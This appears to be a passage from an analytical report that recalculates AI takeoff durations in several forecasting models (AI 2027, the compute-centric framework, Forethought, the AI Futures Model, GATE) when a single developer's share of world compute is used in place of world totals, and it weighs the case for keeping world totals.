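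The speed-up compares a firm with its own recent past, so a small share of world compute doesn't lower it unless the firm has too little compute to run the AI workforce that the simulation assumes. Under the middle values, running a tenth as many copies halves the speed of progress. A firm with 6% of world compute instead of 12% could run half as many copies, which would lower the speed-up from 8 to 6.5 and lengthen the 26 months to 32.

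If the firm also had half as much compute for experiments as the recent progress relied on, the same stretch would take 39 months. With 20% of world compute instead of 12%, it would take 19 to 22 months.

The results change far more for an isolated firm. Suppose the whole field's work produced the recent three-month doubling time, and a firm with 12% of the field's resources lost access to everyone else's research on the day it automated its own. With λ at 0.6, every interval would become 3.6 times as long, and the 26 months would become nearly eight years.

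### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: a different share

Both of the AI Futures Project's models already simulate a single company, so the useful comparison is with a company that has a larger or smaller share of world compute.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives OpenBrain about 10 million H100e in mid-2027, roughly 16% of the world's stock in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a tenth of the compute would allow 40% of the usual speed, which implies that speed rises with the 0.4 power of compute. They also estimate that 30 times as many researchers would triple the pace, which implies a power of about 0.3 for the number of researchers. If a company with fewer chips also has fewer AI researchers as a result, the two powers add up to about 0.7.

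| Company's share | Takeoff, fewer experiments only | Takeoff, fewer AI researchers too |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 19 months | 26 months |
| 12% | 15 months | 16 months |
| 16% (as published) | 13 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 11 months |

Both exponents are largely guesses, and elsewhere the scenario makes research speed roughly proportional to compute. On that assumption, a company with a 6% share would need 35 months. The direction is clear, but the figure in the last column of the first row could easily be off by half a year.

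In the AI Futures Model, the company's compute keeps growing, which limits how much a small share can lengthen takeoff. Suppose takeoff lasts three years for a project with 12% of world compute, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year. A project with 6% needs about nine months to acquire as much compute as the larger project had at the start. Its software also improves during those months, so from then on it is at most nine months behind the larger project's path and reaches superintelligence after at most 3.7 years.

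By the same reasoning, a project with 20% of world compute saves at most about six months, so its takeoff lasts at least 2.5 years. These limits don't depend on λ or on how much experiments delay research, but they assume that both projects start with equally good AI and that their compute grows equally fast. A smaller company that cannot raise money as easily as the leader would fall further behind.

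### Ranking the five durations

The table puts the most sensitive duration first. It assumes that ideas continue to spread between firms as they do now.

| Model | Published value or baseline | 6% share | 12% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 13 months | 19–26 months | 15–16 months | 11–12 months |
| Compute-centric framework | 2.9 years | 3.4–4.4 years | 3.2–3.7 years | 3.0–3.1 years |
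| Forethought (six years of progress) | 26 months | 32–39 months | 26 months | 19–22 months |
| AI Futures Model | 3 years | Up to 3.7 years | 3 years | At least 2.5 years |
| GATE | About 10 years | About 10 years | About 10 years | About 10 years |

AI 2027's takeoff duration changes most, even though the model already used one company's compute. It holds hardware fixed, so a company that starts takeoff short of chips stays short of them. This ranking is fairly secure for a 6% share, which lengthens the takeoff by about 50% to 100%. At 12%, the increase is only 12% to 23%, which overlaps with the range for the compute-centric framework, so that framework's duration could change more.

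The compute-centric framework is the only model whose headline takeoff duration changes because one firm's compute replaces a world total. The duration almost certainly lengthens if the firm's share stays constant, since a lower ceiling on training compute can't speed anything up. The size of the change is much less certain, because it depends on whether the firm makes up for the lower ceiling early, when progress is slow, or late, when AI is doing much of the research. The change is up to a year and a half, the largest of the five models when measured in years instead of percentages.

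Forethought's third place is the least certain ranking. If changing the developer's share of compute doesn't affect the initial speed-up, the duration stays the same and the model ties for last. If ideas stop spreading when takeoff begins, the model probably moves to first, because software is its only source of progress.

The AI Futures Model's ranking near the bottom is more secure, because the nine-month limit holds for any plausible value of λ. GATE's last place is also secure, but only when ranked by takeoff length. Its takeoff dates move by one to two years, which is longer than the whole takeoff in AI 2027.

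The last column, for a 20% share, may be the relevant one for the leading developer if AI can replace all human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. If OpenAI had 12% of world compute at the end of 2025 and its share grows by a third each year, it will have about 21% by the end of 2027. At 20%, the takeoff durations in AI 2027 and the compute-centric framework each change by no more than about 15%. The corrections are larger for companies further behind, which matters for estimating how quickly a rival could follow the leader through takeoff.

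### The case for keeping world totals

Possible reasons to use world compute totals for training and research are that ideas spread between firms, a leading firm's share can rise, and governments may merge competing projects.

There is good evidence that ideas spread between developers. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that Chinese AI was about six months behind the best American models, and cited an analysis that put the gap at four months. They thought all of China had only about 12% of the world's AI compute. Companies with so few chips could hardly stay this close if they had to discover everything themselves, though some also train on the outputs of American models. It is therefore reasonable to treat the world's research as pooled in the years before takeoff.

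The argument that findings spread between firms is weaker support for using world compute totals when takeoff is fast. In Forethought's middle run, the first year's worth of progress takes less than three months. A firm that received its rivals' findings four months late would be getting ideas about a year and a half out of date, measured in progress at today's pace. The same delay matters little in GATE, where takeoff lasts a decade. The argument therefore works best for the models with slow takeoffs, which are also the models that use world totals.

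The argument that a developer's share of world compute can rise is a serious objection to the recalculated figures for the compute-centric framework. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together use 20% of world compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. At the same rates, a single developer with 12% would have 16% after one year and 28% after three.

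A developer putting 40% of its chips into one run could reach Davidson's 10% ceiling once its share of world compute reached 25%, after about two and a half years. In a takeoff of three years or more, the developer would therefore regain most of the lost room to scale up the run, and the original headline result would need little correction. A one-year takeoff would end before the developer's share had grown enough to help.

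A developer's share of world compute can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, the developer's compute grows only as fast as the world's. In Epoch AI's example, the leading companies' growth would fall from fourfold to threefold a year, or from 0.60 to 0.48 orders of magnitude. If AI's abilities grow in proportion to compute growth, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, progress would slow by a fifth, and the same advance would take about 26% longer. Epoch AI estimates that to keep up fourfold growth after that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy. A model that tracks only the world's compute would show no slowdown, because the world's growth rate wouldn't have changed.

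Mergers are more speculative. AI 2027 projected that China would combine its AI compute in one national project, which would have about 12% of the world total by the end of 2027. As of August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had seen no sign of this and thought they would probably have heard if it were happening. Even then, the merged project would have about the same share as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so using the world total would still overstate its compute about eightfold.

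A merger of the leading American developers would make a bigger difference. The five largest had between 38% and half of world compute at the end of 2025, and AI 2027's merged project reaches 50%. With λ at 0.5 and fixed hardware, a project with half of the world's research input takes 1.4 times as long as the whole world would if it pooled its input, compared with 2.9 times for a firm with 12%. The world total would therefore be a tolerable approximation of the merged project's compute.

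Assuming such a merger from the first day of takeoff is harder to defend, because governments would probably act only after AI had become alarming, when part of the takeoff was already over. A modeller could represent a later merger as a sudden jump in the developer's share of compute. With a λ of 0.5, a jump from 12% to 50% roughly doubles the speed of research, so a merger halfway through a one-year takeoff would shorten it by about three months.
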